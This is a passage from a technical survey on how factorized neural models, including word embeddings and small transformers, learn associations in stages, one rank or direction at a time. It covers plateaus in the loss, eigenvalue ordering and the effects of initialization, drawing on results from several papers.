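At rank 1, every item has the average properties of all four. At rank 2, the canary has the average properties of an animal, so it wrongly has half a tendency to swim. The last two modes have equal singular values, so they grow together and remove this kind of error from both pairs. The score for "canaries fly" therefore rises in three stages, and no single step stores that fact.

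*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* introduced this account of why networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. In its data, the dimension that separates animals from plants has a larger singular value than those that separate birds from fish or flowers from trees, because it accounts for more of the training set.

### The data-sparsity matrix

Zhao and Thrampoulidis applied the idea to next-word prediction. They trained a separate vector for each context directly, instead of using a network to compute it. The scores are then a product of a word matrix and a context matrix, so the model is a factorized memory whose inputs are whole contexts.

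Their theory uses a matrix with one row per word and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data, no matter how often, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's mean from its entries gives the data-sparsity matrix. For example, in a vocabulary of ten words, the column for a context with four possible successors has 0.6 for each successor and −0.4 for each of the other six words.

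In their illustration, the contexts have the form "The organism that [attribute] is", and the next word is an animal or a plant. The matrix has rank 6. Its top mode separates animals from plants, and the second separates mammals from other animals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis then trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings on this kind of data. They grouped contexts by their sets of possible successors and compared the true group with the predicted one:

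| Epoch | State of the predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Untrained |
| 20 | Broad groups such as animals and plants have emerged |
| 40 | Finer groups, such as "lives in water" and "reproduces with pollen", begin to develop |
| 200 | The finer groups have developed |

This matches the predicted order, but the comparison tracks predictions, not the rank of any product of weights. The data set is also small and constructed, with an unusually clean hierarchy.

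The proof covers a simpler case, using the exact solution for square loss and an aligned start, with the data-sparsity matrix as the target. Zhao and Thrampoulidis chose this target because cross-entropy training leads toward it in the long run. Near zero, however, growth depends on the matrix R₀, which contains the frequencies of contexts and words. A context with more weight than another in one matrix can have less in the other. With 16 words and equally frequent contexts, a context with eight equally likely successors has a column of length 2 in the data-sparsity matrix, and one with two successors has a column of length 1.3. In R₀, the corresponding lengths are in the ratio 0.25 to 0.66, because a broad context spreads its probability over more words. Their theorem therefore does not establish the early order under cross-entropy, although in their simulations with that loss, the largest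 singular values of the scores began to grow first.

A second experiment tests the effect of shared answers in image classification. Suppose half of the classes are common, with n₁ examples each, and half are rare, with n₂ each. The data-sparsity matrix has singular value √n₁ for distinctions among common classes, √((n₁ + n₂)/2) for the distinction between common and rare classes, and √n₂ for distinctions among rare classes. The first and last values follow the √k rule, but without the division by N.

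Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a three-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, with two classes of 100 examples and two classes of 10. The three singular values are 10, 7.4 and 3.2. By step 13, the network recognized the common classes but misclassified the rare ones. By step 55, it confused only the two rare classes with each other, and by step 60 it made no errors. The images have overlapping features, so the √k rule is only approximate here, but the order of learning matches its prediction. In a separate square-loss simulation, Zhao and Thrampoulidis reweighted the examples to equalize the singular values, and all the modes then grew at the same time.

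Modes of natural text are also harder to interpret than these examples suggest. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built data-sparsity matrices with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories, and from Wikipedia text. Most individual modes had no clear meaning, but when they grouped words by the signs of their entries in the top five to seven modes, categories such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months appeared. In the stories, the first two modes together picked out verbs, the third separated past from present tense, and the fifth separated "-ing" forms from other present-tense verbs. Each learning step adds a single direction, so a grammatical category can take several steps to become complete.

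### Word embeddings that grow one dimension at a time

The most direct evidence from real text comes from word embeddings, and the method grew out of work on images. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that learn to give similar embeddings to two crops of the same image. One such training method, Barlow Twins, compares the embeddings of the two crops and pushes their correlation matrix toward the identity, so that each embedding dimension carries separate information. For a linear model with weights W, a simplified version of the loss is

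‖WΓWᵀ − I‖²,

where Γ measures how the features of the two crops vary together. There is only one weight matrix, but it occurs twice in the loss because the method multiplies embeddings by each other. Zero is therefore a saddle here too. The model learns the eigenvectors of Γ in order of their eigenvalues, and each one lowers the loss by 1.

Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a deep image network, with three methods of this type. From small initial weights, the embeddings and hidden layers gained dimensions in clear steps, at the same times. With ordinary initialization and learning rates, the steps were less distinct, and two of the methods seemed to add a few directions at a time. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps. The theory closely predicted the timing and directions only for the linear model. For the deep networks, its predictions captured a little over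 half of the space the embeddings occupied, even when the researchers used information from the trained network.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a text model that the theory describes much more closely. Word2vec gives each word an embedding and trains the inner products of the embeddings. It raises the inner product of two words that occur near each other and lowers it for randomly paired words. Karkada and colleagues made three simplifications. They used the same embedding for a word in both roles, approximated the loss by a quadratic function of the inner products, and weighted the word pairs so that the curvature of the loss was the same for each. If V holds one embedding in each row, the loss is then, up to constants,

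‖VVᵀ − M‖², with M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j)/(P_ij + P_iP_j).

Here P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M_ij is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never occur together. The model is thus a symmetric factorized memory with a square loss that weights every word pair equally. From a small initialization, it learns the eigenvectors of M in order of their eigenvalues until it has used all its embedding dimensions.

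The equal weighting removes the advantage that frequency gave in the earlier examples, so a word such as "the" gains nothing from being common. The model learns a mode early if many words share the co-occurrence pattern it describes. Ordinary word2vec approximates equal weighting by discarding many occurrences of common words.

Karkada and colleagues trained both versions on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 embedding dimensions. The singular values of the simplified model rose in steps close to the predicted times, although training used small random batches, finite steps and a fairly large initialization. In ordinary word2vec, the singular vectors mixed slightly during training, but the overall course was similar. The words closest to selected modes were:

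| Mode in word2vec | Some of the closest words | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank | Biography |
| 2 | government, council, national, established | Government |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface | Geography |
| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive, naval | War |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker | Unclear |

The earliest modes are broad Wikipedia topics, not individual word pairs. Some useful relations take several steps to learn. Karkada and colleagues examined difference vectors such as "man" minus "woman", which allow word2vec to complete analogies. A typical difference was concentrated in a handful of the top modes. As the model added modes, it first captured more of what the differences had in common, then added noise that varied between pairs.

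The simplified model solved 65 percent of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68 percent for word2vec, so the simplifications preserve most of the embeddings' usefulness. The solution requires equal weighting, because it is unknown which low-rank matrix results from training with general weights. The formula for an aligned start is exact. For a small random start, Karkada and colleagues gave a derivation that lacks rigorous bounds on the discarded terms.

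### Single tokens before combinations

All these models start from averages over pairs: a token with an answer, a context with a word, or a word with its neighbour. But some tasks require combinations of tokens, and *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) studies when token embeddings come to reflect them. The paper's simplest model adds the embeddings of all input tokens, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

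The gradient of an embedding can be expanded into terms of increasing order. The lowest term contains the distribution of answers for that token alone, which is the token's column of the association matrix, up to a factor of the token's frequency. The next term also involves one context token, and each later term involves one more. Each context token multiplies the term by another embedding. With small initialization, these embeddings start small, so the lowest term dominates early training and the others become important only after the embeddings have grown.

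Addition and modular addition show how much the lowest term can matter. In the addition task, the inputs are two numbers from 1 to N and the answer is their sum. Each input number has N possible sums, and the ranges of sums for a and b differ by only |a − b| values at each end. Neighbouring numbers therefore have similar answer distributions. The number embeddings formed an ordered curve early in training, and odd and even numbers separated only later.

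In modular addition, the answer is the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by N. Each number appears equally often with all N answers, so the association matrix becomes zero once the average output vector is subtracted. As the theory predicts, the embeddings of all the numbers at first pointed in nearly the same direction, so the model could not distinguish them. Accuracy stayed low until the higher-order terms took effect, and the embeddings then formed a ring. Starting from small weights can therefore delay learning when the answer depends only on a combination of inputs.

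Yao and colleagues measured the change by comparing similarities between embeddings with similarities between answer statistics. Agreement with the lowest-order statistics was almost perfect early in training and then fell substantially. Agreement with the next order remained high, but that comparison used weights refitted at each point in training. It has a built-in advantage because one choice of weights reproduces the lower-order statistics. A more decisive test replaced the nonlinear function with a K-th power. Such a network can use combinations of at most K tokens, and it learned modular addition of L numbers only when K was at least L.

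This staircase describes the order in which statistics are learned, not the order in which ranks are added. The answer distributions of single tokens can already contain many modes, which may become active one by one before any combination of tokens matters. Yao and colleagues also derived the corresponding terms for an attention head, where the attention weights determine how strongly each token contributes.

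### Fixed and trained embeddings

Word2vec stores associations in the embeddings themselves, which are the factors, so it has no separate matrix for them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call such storage geometric memory when the trained embeddings also reflect distances between unconnected nodes, as in their graph experiments. They compared it with a lookup table, in which a trained matrix associates arbitrary embeddings.

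Deep models can store associations either in a lookup table or geometrically. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings and trained a single layer between them, several small models still memorized every edge. When they trained the embeddings as well, the same models stored the edges geometrically. The lookup table took about two training steps to learn in wide models, whereas the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. Newly initialized token embeddings are nearly perpendicular, which makes the lookup table quick to learn.

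The middle layer was then removed to study the geometry by itself. The remaining model resembles Node2Vec, a method for embedding graphs, and its score matrix is VVᵀ, with one embedding per row of V. It was trained with cross-entropy on the edges alone, without regularization. Even with 100 embedding dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, the embeddings settled on a few eigenvectors that describe the graph's global structure. For a cycle and a grid, only two dimensions remained.

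For a cycle of 12 nodes, a short calculation explains why the rank stops growing at two. If the embeddings are evenly spaced on a circle, the loss is lowest when the squared radius is about 4.1. The model then gives a node itself probability 0.41 and each of its two neighbours 0.24. The next candidate mode is a pattern with two full waves around the cycle. The average product of the pattern's values, suitably scaled, is 0.50 for connected nodes and 0.57 for pairs drawn from the model's predictions, so adding the pattern would raise the loss. Subtracting it would lower the loss, but VVᵀ cannot have a negative eigenvalue. The same is true of every remaining pattern, so the stopping condition of greedy low-rank learning is met. Since the loss is convex in VVᵀ, the two-dimensional arrangement is the best possible one, however many dimensions are available.

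The obstacle disappears if the input and output embeddings are separate or have a trainable layer between them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed that such models often use patterns that correspond to negative eigenvalues, in which neighbouring nodes lie far apart, and explained that these patterns help lower a node's score with itself.

The calculation depends on the symmetry of the cycle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave a partial analysis for other graphs, in which training gradually removes the lower eigenvectors from the embeddings, but they left open when this happens and how fast. For deep models, the harder problem is that it remains unclear why training moves on to a geometric arrangement when these models can store a lookup table instead. They find the table quickly, and on sparse graphs it is at most about twice as complex as the geometry. A theory of rank growth in a two-factor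 product can't explain this, because the product has no separate table that competes with the geometry.

### Why rank does not count stored facts

In the city example, a rank-1 memory stores eight associations because they share an answer. Associations with distinct answers do not need one mode each either if the language model picks the answer with the highest score, because the correct answer only has to score above the others. By contrast, reproducing N perpendicular output vectors exactly, as square loss demands, requires rank N.

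If training can choose the embeddings, rank 2 is enough for any number of associations. One solution places N inputs at equal angles on a circle and gives each answer the same position as its input. The score is the cosine of the angle between input and answer, so the correct answer always scores highest. With eight associations, the correct answer scores 1 and its nearest competitors score 0.71. With 100, the lead shrinks to 0.002, so the memory would need large weights to give the correct answer a high probability.

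Random embeddings need more rank, but still far less than one mode per association. Theorem 1 of Nichani and colleagues concerns inputs and answers with random vectors of length one in d dimensions, where every input has its own answer. With high probability, a matrix of rank m can store about md associations, up to logarithmic factors. Their construction is

W = (Σ_x u_f(x) e_xᵀ)(v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_mv_mᵀ),

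where the v_i are random vectors with entries of typical size one. The second factor limits the rank to m while roughly preserving the inner products between embeddings.

A rough estimate shows where md comes from. The correct answer to x receives a score of about m, because each v_i contributes about 1. If m is no larger than d, another input's embedding has an inner product of about √m with e_x after passing through the second factor, and its output vector overlaps with a given wrong answer by about 1/√d. These contributions have random signs, so N of them add up to about √(Nm/d). This interference is smaller than the correct answer's score of m if N is less than about md.

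For an attention head with m = 64 in a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, md is 262,144. The logarithmic factors reduce this number, but the capacity can still far exceed the rank. The result depends on the embeddings. With one-hot embeddings, even a full-rank matrix stores only d associations, because there are only d inputs.

Shared answers reduced the rank needed in the city example, but with random embeddings they can reduce the capacity of a full matrix from about d² to about d. If many inputs share an answer that is wrong for the input being scored, all of them add interference to that answer's score, and the interference is strong because their output vectors are identical.

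The theorem shows that a suitable low-rank matrix exists, and one gradient step can produce it if one factor stays fixed at its random initial values. It does not show that training both factors from small initial values produces such a matrix. The construction spreads every association over m random directions, while training from small initial values builds up the leading modes of the data first. Two products of factors can therefore have the same rank but store very different numbers of facts.

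## Plateaus in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks

When the loss of a transformer stays level and then drops, a product of two small factors may have just gained a direction, but other causes can produce the same curve. For example, an attention head multiplies its attention weights by its values, so the loss can stay level because the head does not yet attend to the right token. Many directions or none may appear when that plateau ends. Small transformers trained on synthetic tasks are simple enough that researchers can check which weights grow at each drop.

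### A fact that depends on two tokens

In the factual-recall task of Nichani and colleagues, each prompt contains one subject, such as France, and one relation, such as "capital", at random positions among noise tokens, followed by an end token. The model has to give the answer, here Paris. There are S subjects and R relations. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer.

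The analysis uses one head of linear attention with fixed, perpendicular embeddings. The score of an answer a is then a sum over the tokens z in the prompt:

score(a) = Σ_z k_z v_z(a).

The key-query matrix contains the numbers k_z, where k_z is the attention from the end token to z. The output-value matrix contains the numbers v_z(a), where v_z(a) is the amount z adds to the score of a when the head attends to z. Each is a single trained matrix, not a product of two.

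The loss is cross-entropy, which is convex in the products k_z v_z(a), so training these products directly would give no plateaus. The model trains k_z and the vector v_z separately, and gradient flow gives

dv_z/dt = k_z g_z and dk_z/dt = v_zᵀg_z.

Here g_z is the frequency of z times the difference between the true distribution of answers to prompts containing z and the model's average prediction for those prompts. Both speeds are zero when k_z and v_z are zero, so each token's weights have to grow away from a saddle.

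At the start, the model gives every answer the same probability. If all RD answers are equally common, the weights of a token grow exponentially at these rates:

- relation: (1/R)·√((R − 1)/(RD))
- subject: (1/S)·√((D − 1)/(RD))

Nichani and colleagues trained this model with S = 16, R = 4 and D = 8, starting all weights at 10⁻⁵. The rates are then 0.077 for relations and 0.029 for subjects, so relation weights reach order one after about 150 units of time and subject weights after about 390. Learning the relations does not speed up learning the subjects. Averaged over the four relations, the model's predictions for prompts about France are still uniform over all 32 answers, so g_z for France stays the same.

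The loss curve had the matching shape, starting at log 32 (3.47), pausing at log 8 (2.08), and then falling to zero. During the pause, the model's output depended only on the relation. When prompted for the capital of France, it gave every capital the same probability, which Nichani and colleagues describe as a form of hallucination. A softmax head with fixed random embeddings went through a similar stage. The loss that counts any answer of the right relation as correct fell to zero while the corresponding loss for subjects was still far from zero.

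Nichani and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that this stage occurs if there are many more subjects than relations. They assume that all subject-relation pairs are equally frequent, that S is at least 8R√(2D), and that there are enough different noise tokens. For any tolerance, one can then choose α and a time limit such that all weights for subjects and noise tokens stay below √α up to that limit. At some moment before the limit, the model's predictions match the answer distribution for the relation alone, within the tolerance. In a companion theorem, they show that the loss eventually goes to zero.

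The condition on S comes from a cautious bound. The proof bounds the growth rate of subject weights by 2/S, whatever the model predicts. Relation weights need a time of at most about R√(2D)·log(1/α) to grow, and if the condition holds, a subject weight can grow by a factor of at most α^(−1/4) in that time. With R = 4 and D = 8, the condition requires at least 128 subjects, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment with 16. Training still paused in that experiment because relation weights actually grow 2.6 times as fast as subject weights. The order can reverse with other numbers. With 4 subjects, 16 relations and 4 answers per relation, subject weights would grow 1.8 times as fast as relation weights, and the model would first learn to give some fact about the right country.

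Each drop in the loss adds more than one direction to the output-value matrix. The four relations are equally frequent, so their weights grow together. Because their vectors v_z sum to zero, the matrix gains three equally strong directions in the first drop. The weights for the sixteen subjects also grow together and add at most fifteen more directions in the second. In the key-query matrix, only the column for the end token affects the output, so this matrix never uses more than one direction. The plateau is the time between the growth of the relation weights and the growth of the subject weights, and it arises because the model multiplies attention by values. The experiment therefore does not provide evidence that rank grows one step at a time. The weights for relations of unequal frequency would grow one after another, but this experiment did not include such relations.

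In a later study, *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) put the facts into a frozen feed-forward layer and trained only attention scores between positions, so attention and storage did not have to grow together. They proved that the number of training sequences needed to use the stored facts grows only polylogarithmically with the number of facts.

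### One key-query matrix or two

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested factorization directly in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* by keeping the task fixed and changing only the number of factors for the key and query weights. Each training sequence contains N pairs (x_n, y_n) with y_n = wᵀx_n, followed by a new input x_q, and the model has to predict wᵀx_q. The inputs have D dimensions and covariance Λ. The vector w changes with every sequence, so the weights have no facts to store and must learn how to use the examples.

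Linear attention computes the average β of the products y_n x_n, which is close to Λw for long sequences. The right prediction is then βᵀΛ⁻¹x_q, so the model has to learn the inverse of Λ. With several heads i, the two versions of the model are

merged: βᵀ(Σ_i v_i U_i)x_q, and separate: βᵀ(Σ_i v_i k_i q_iᵀ)x_q.

Each v_i is a trained number, each U_i is a full matrix, and k_i and q_i are key and query vectors. With at least D heads, both versions can represent any matrix in the middle and reach the same final solution, so they differ only in how they train.

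The merged version is still a product of v_i and U_i, so it also starts at a saddle. But if the entries of each U_i are written as one long vector, the model is a linear network with a single output. Its association matrix is a single row containing the entries of Λ², so it has only one mode. Zhang and colleagues showed that the only resting points are zero and the best solution. From a small start, the loss stays level for about log(1/α)/‖Λ²‖, where ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and then drops once. The middle matrix begins to grow in proportion to Λ², so all D directions appear together.

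The separate version has 2^D resting functions, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of Λ. From a small start, training visits D + 1 of them and adds the eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues. At each drop, the key and query vectors of one head turn toward the next eigenvector and grow, which adds one rank-one term to the matrix in the middle. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with four heads, 31 examples per sequence and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula gives these losses for the plateaus:

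| Eigenvectors learned | Loss | Next eigenvalue | Relative time to learn the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.14 | none | |

The simulated losses matched these values in six runs from different random starts. The last column compares the times from the same small starting size. These times are proportional to 1/λ² for an eigenvalue λ. If training stops on a plateau, the model performs regression using only the directions it has learned so far, which are those in which the inputs vary most. In experiments, softmax attention also showed one drop in loss with merged weights and several with separate weights, though the theory does not cover softmax attention.

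The contrast is the cleanest evidence that factorization itself creates steps, because the data, the possible functions and the final solution are the same in both versions. The resting points follow from a proof. The path between them relies on an assumed form of the weights, which Zhang and colleagues based on partial derivations and simulations. It reduces each step to one equation, which for long sequences is

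dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³v⁵.

Near zero, the growth is proportional to v² because a head multiplies its value weight, key vector and query vector. As in other products of three factors, the steps are then separated by random differences in starting size as well as by the eigenvalues.

Real heads have more than one key-query pair, which makes most of the steps hard to see in the loss. When each head had R pairs, Zhang and colleagues saw long plateaus only where the number of learned eigenvectors was a multiple of R. With eight input dimensions, there were eight such plateaus for R = 1, four for R = 2 and two for R = 4. All R pairs of a head share one value weight. Once that weight is large, the next pair grows exponentially, as in a product of two factors. In the example with four eigenvalues, a new head that starts at size 0.01 takes about 1,100 units of time to learn the second eigenvector. A second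 pair in the head that has already learned the first eigenvector would take about 39. Long plateaus therefore occur while a new head is starting to grow, and most new directions are learned without a long plateau. If this carries over to heads with 64 or 128 dimensions, their rank could grow one direction at a time while the loss curve shows little sign of it.

Other work has examined the same split. Training two factors A and B moves their product W at the speed

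dW/dt = −(AAᵀG + GBᵀB),

where G is the gradient for W. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) describes this effect as a rescaling of the gradient that depends on the current weights, for both the key-query and the output-value product. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the key and query matrices start as the same small multiple of the identity. Their principal directions then stay fixed, and each coordinate grows independently, as in the aligned start for a factorized memory. The steps also depend on the optimizer: under a variant of gradient flow modelled on Muon, all heads learn at the same time, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026).

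*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) trained linear attention without a value matrix, once with the key and query matrices merged into one and once with them separate. When data were scarce, the two training curves were similar, although the model with separate matrices ended with a lower test error. This similarity does not by itself contradict the theory, which predicts distinct steps only when the starting weights are small and the eigenvalues are well separated.

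### Outer weights first, attention second

Because a softmax head with small weights starts with nearly uniform attention, its output-value product can grow before its key-query product, as the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues implies for diagonal heads. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analyzed this order for a one-layer transformer with full weight matrices that sorts sequences into two classes. To leading order, the loss depends on the weights only through

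vᵀW_V W₁w₂,

where v is the sum of the input vectors weighted by their labels of 1 or −1, W_V is the value matrix, and W₁ and w₂ are the weights of the feed-forward layer. The key and query matrices appear only in terms with two more small factors.

In the first stage, the three matrices in this expression grow together. Chen and Luo proved that they leave the neighbourhood of zero with probability one. This takes a time proportional to 1/α because there are three factors. The vectors that make up the value matrix turn toward a common direction or its opposite, which Chen and Luo call condensation. Their proof of condensation assumes certain sign relations among the weights, which they checked in experiments but did not derive.

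The analysis also assumes that these weights have almost stopped changing when the second stage begins. The key and query matrices then grow, and each becomes close to a low-rank matrix relative to its size. Chen and Luo call this rank collapse. It is compatible with rank growth, since the exact solution for square loss also begins with a fall in stable rank. The task limits what the first stage can show, because a single output gives the association only one direction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that values are learned before attention than that rank grows in a long series of steps.

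Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, followed a similar model further. It has an embedding, an output projection, and a key and a query matrix, but no separate value matrix. In the data, the next token either repeats the current one, with a fixed probability, or comes from a fixed distribution π, in which one token is frequent and the others are about equally rare. The changes occur in four stages:

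| Stage | What grows | New direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Condensation | Embedding and output projection | Yes, one in their product |
| Focus | Key and query matrices; attention moves to the frequent token | Yes, one in their product |
| Dilution | The difference between the embeddings of frequent and rare tokens | No |
| New direction | Embeddings that separate the rare tokens | Yes, in the embeddings |

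The first stage adds only one direction because the average over a long context is close to the token frequencies π, whatever the current token is. The gradient for the product of embedding and projection is therefore a single outer product of π and π minus its mean. All embeddings grow along one vector, each in proportion to its token's frequency. Training then approaches a saddle where the model predicts the overall frequencies after every token. This saddle is at a finite distance because the next token is uncertain.

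At the saddle, the key and query matrices follow

dW_Q/dt = c hhᵀW_K and dW_K/dt = c hhᵀW_Q,

where h is the direction of the embeddings and c is a positive number. These are the equations of a small two-factor product with a single mode. The wait takes about log(1/α)/c, and the plateau is therefore a true wait for a rank-one direction, this time in the attention scores. If the current token said nothing about the next one, c would be zero and attention would not start to grow in this way.

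In dilution, by contrast, all the matrices keep rank one, but the embeddings of the frequent token and of the rare tokens change in opposite directions along the same line. The rare tokens then attend less to the frequent one. The model can thus enter another stage without a change in rank.

Afterwards, training approaches another resting point. If the rare tokens are exactly equally frequent, nothing in the linearized equations drives the weights away from it. Chen and colleagues analyzed a case with three tokens, in which the frequencies of the two rare ones differ from a shared value by a small amount δ. Under a mild condition, a new direction then grows at a rate proportional to δ, so the model takes longer to separate the rare tokens when their frequencies are closer.

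The simulations used four tokens with frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. Between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most frequent token increased for every current token, then decreased for all except that token. The cycle repeated for the second most frequent token and then for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the theory applies again to the remaining tokens, but they proved only the first cycle, and only stage by stage.

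They also trained the simplified model on Wikipedia text and on children's stories. Attention moved to frequent tokens, such as "the" and spaces, and later moved away from them. For the word "continue" in one test sequence, attention went to a space, spread out again, then settled on the word itself. These measurements of attention and embedding lengths support the cycle of focus and dilution, but they do not establish that each cycle adds one direction.

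### Heads that learn the same pattern first

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained a transformer with three heads on sequences in which each token depended on the previous twelve. Those twelve positions formed three groups of four. Each group influenced the next token through its own matrix, and the nearest group had the largest effect. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

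Yüksel and colleagues compared the full model's predictions with those of transformers that could read only the previous four, eight or twelve tokens. The full model's predictions first approached those of the four-token model, then the eight-token model, and finally the twelve-token model. Each stage therefore added an attention pattern together with the matrix that processes what the head reads. With less training data, the model went through fewer stages and used only the nearer positions.

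A simplified version with square loss shows what the new direction is. The prediction is

Σ_k V_k X s_k,

where X holds the input vectors, s_k contains the attention weights of head k, and V_k is its value matrix. If one writes each V_k as a long vector, the sum of the outer products of these vectors with the s_k is a single matrix. Yüksel and colleagues proved that, with whitened inputs, training fits this matrix to a target. When each group contains one position, the singular values of the target are the strengths of the groups. Each stage adds one mode to this matrix. The value matrix in that mode can still have full rank, as the target matrices in the experiments did. A measurement of the value matrices alone would then find many directions appearing at once.

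Merging the key and query matrices removed the stages in in-context regression but not in this task, because the remaining products differ. In the merged regression model, each head's value is a single number, so the corresponding matrix has one row and can gain only one mode. Here the values are matrices, and the product of values and attention has a separate mode for each group. Separate key and query matrices are therefore sufficient for stages in in-context regression but not necessary in this task.

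The plateaus also have a cause that a plain factorized memory lacks. At first all heads learn the same mode, each contributing part of it. If their starting weights are exactly equal, they stay equal, and in the experiments the model never learned a second pattern. With small random differences, one head eventually diverges from the others. It diverges slowly because its softmax already puts nearly all the attention on one position, so small changes in the scores have little effect. In the simplified model, its value matrix begins to change before its attention shifts, and until then the other heads cancel the resulting error.

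The number of stages still depends on the strengths of the groups. When all three had the same strength, there were only two stages, because the model learned one pattern and then the other two together. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the model approaches the first pattern from a suitable starting point. They also prove that one head moves to the next pattern from another suitable starting point, but only in a simplified system. They do not prove that training passes from one of these starting points to the next.

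### When a model cannot yet find the name

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) attribute the plateau in a larger experiment to attention. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the test biographies used sentences that the model had not seen for that person. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed at the level achievable without information about individuals until the model began to learn facts such as who was born where.

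This resembles the pause at log D in the task of Nichani and colleagues, with names as subjects and types of attribute as relations. To find out what ends the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different times during training, then trained a new model from scratch with the saved patterns in place of its own. The new model learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention at that stage went to the words for the type of attribute instead of the name.

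Attention to names also rose during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the model was forming a circuit that carries information from the name to the position where the answer appears. Without this circuit, the error signal from a wrongly predicted birthplace spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name. Another circuit, which combines the parts of a name, formed within a few hundred steps, so it cannot explain the plateau.

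This explanation is compatible with a saddle. In the equations of Nichani and colleagues, fixing the attention k_z at its trained value leaves dv_z/dt = k_z g_z, so v_z starts to learn immediately. Fixing one trained factor therefore removes the plateau in a product of two factors, as trained attention did in the experiment. The result is good evidence that attention has to develop before storage can begin, but it does not show how many directions the attention weights gain. If names share a component in their embeddings, one new direction in a key-query product could make the head attend to all of them. Separate directions for different names would also fit the observed patterns.

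The length of the plateau does not settle the matter either. It was almost proportional to the number of people, which Zucchet and colleagues took as support for a statistical explanation: the model must see several biographies of the same person to discover that the attributes belong to that person. But a saddle predicts the same proportionality. In the task of Nichani and colleagues, subject weights become active after a time of

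S·√(RD/(D − 1))·log(1/α),

which doubles if the number of subjects doubles, even though the calculation uses the exact average loss and involves no sampling. The three phases also appeared when Zucchet and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, which passes information along the sequence step by step. Whatever delays the learning of individual facts is therefore not specific to products of key and query matrices.

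## How initialization, data and optimizer alter the steps

In the theory, each step occurs only after two small factors have grown, at a rate determined by a singular value of the data. If this is correct, larger initial weights should shorten the delay before each step, and data with closely spaced singular values should make the steps harder to tell apart. An optimizer that ignores the size of the gradient should remove the delays.

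### Larger initial weights

In the earlier example with three associations, raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 makes every wait three times shorter:

| Frequency | Half-learning time, α = 0.001 | Half-learning time, α = 0.1 | Rise from 10 to 90 percent, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 to 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 4.0 to 11.3 |
| 0.2 | 34.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 to 17.0 |

Each rise takes as long as before, so the rises now overlap. At t = 6, the three strengths are 0.80, 0.27 and 0.10. From about t = 5, the loss falls more and more slowly, without a second plateau. The first two steps are distinct under the condition for separate transitions only if α is below about 0.012, and the last two only if it is below about 0.004.

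This aligned, balanced start cannot show what happens at still larger scales, because at α = 1 the memory would already contain the answers. With random factors, A and B can be large while their product stays small, because the random entries partly cancel. If the inner dimension w is large, AAᵀ and BᵀB are both close to τ times the identity matrix, where τ = wα². The product then moves at the speed

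dW/dt = AAᵀE + EBᵀB ≈ 2τE.

This is gradient flow on W itself, running 2τ times as fast. The approximation fails once W has singular values comparable to τ. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, proved that for a wide inner dimension, AAᵀ stays close to the square root of WWᵀ + τ²I throughout training, and BᵀB stays close to the square root of WᵀW + τ²I. For an aligned mode with one-hot inputs, this gives

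ds/dt = 2p√(s² + τ²)(1 − s).

A mode weaker than τ grows as it would in a directly trained matrix. A mode stronger than τ grows at a rate nearly proportional to its strength, as in a factorized memory with small initialization. The threshold applies to each mode separately, so W can have modes in both regimes at once.

A mismatch between the factors has the same effect as a large scale. For a single pair of numbers, (a² + b²)² equals (a² − b²)² + 4s², and training preserves a² − b², so the pair follows the same equation with τ equal to |a² − b²|/2. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows this effect in exact solutions for linear networks, where the singular values follow S-shaped curves when the two factors have matching scales and exponential curves when one is much larger than the other.

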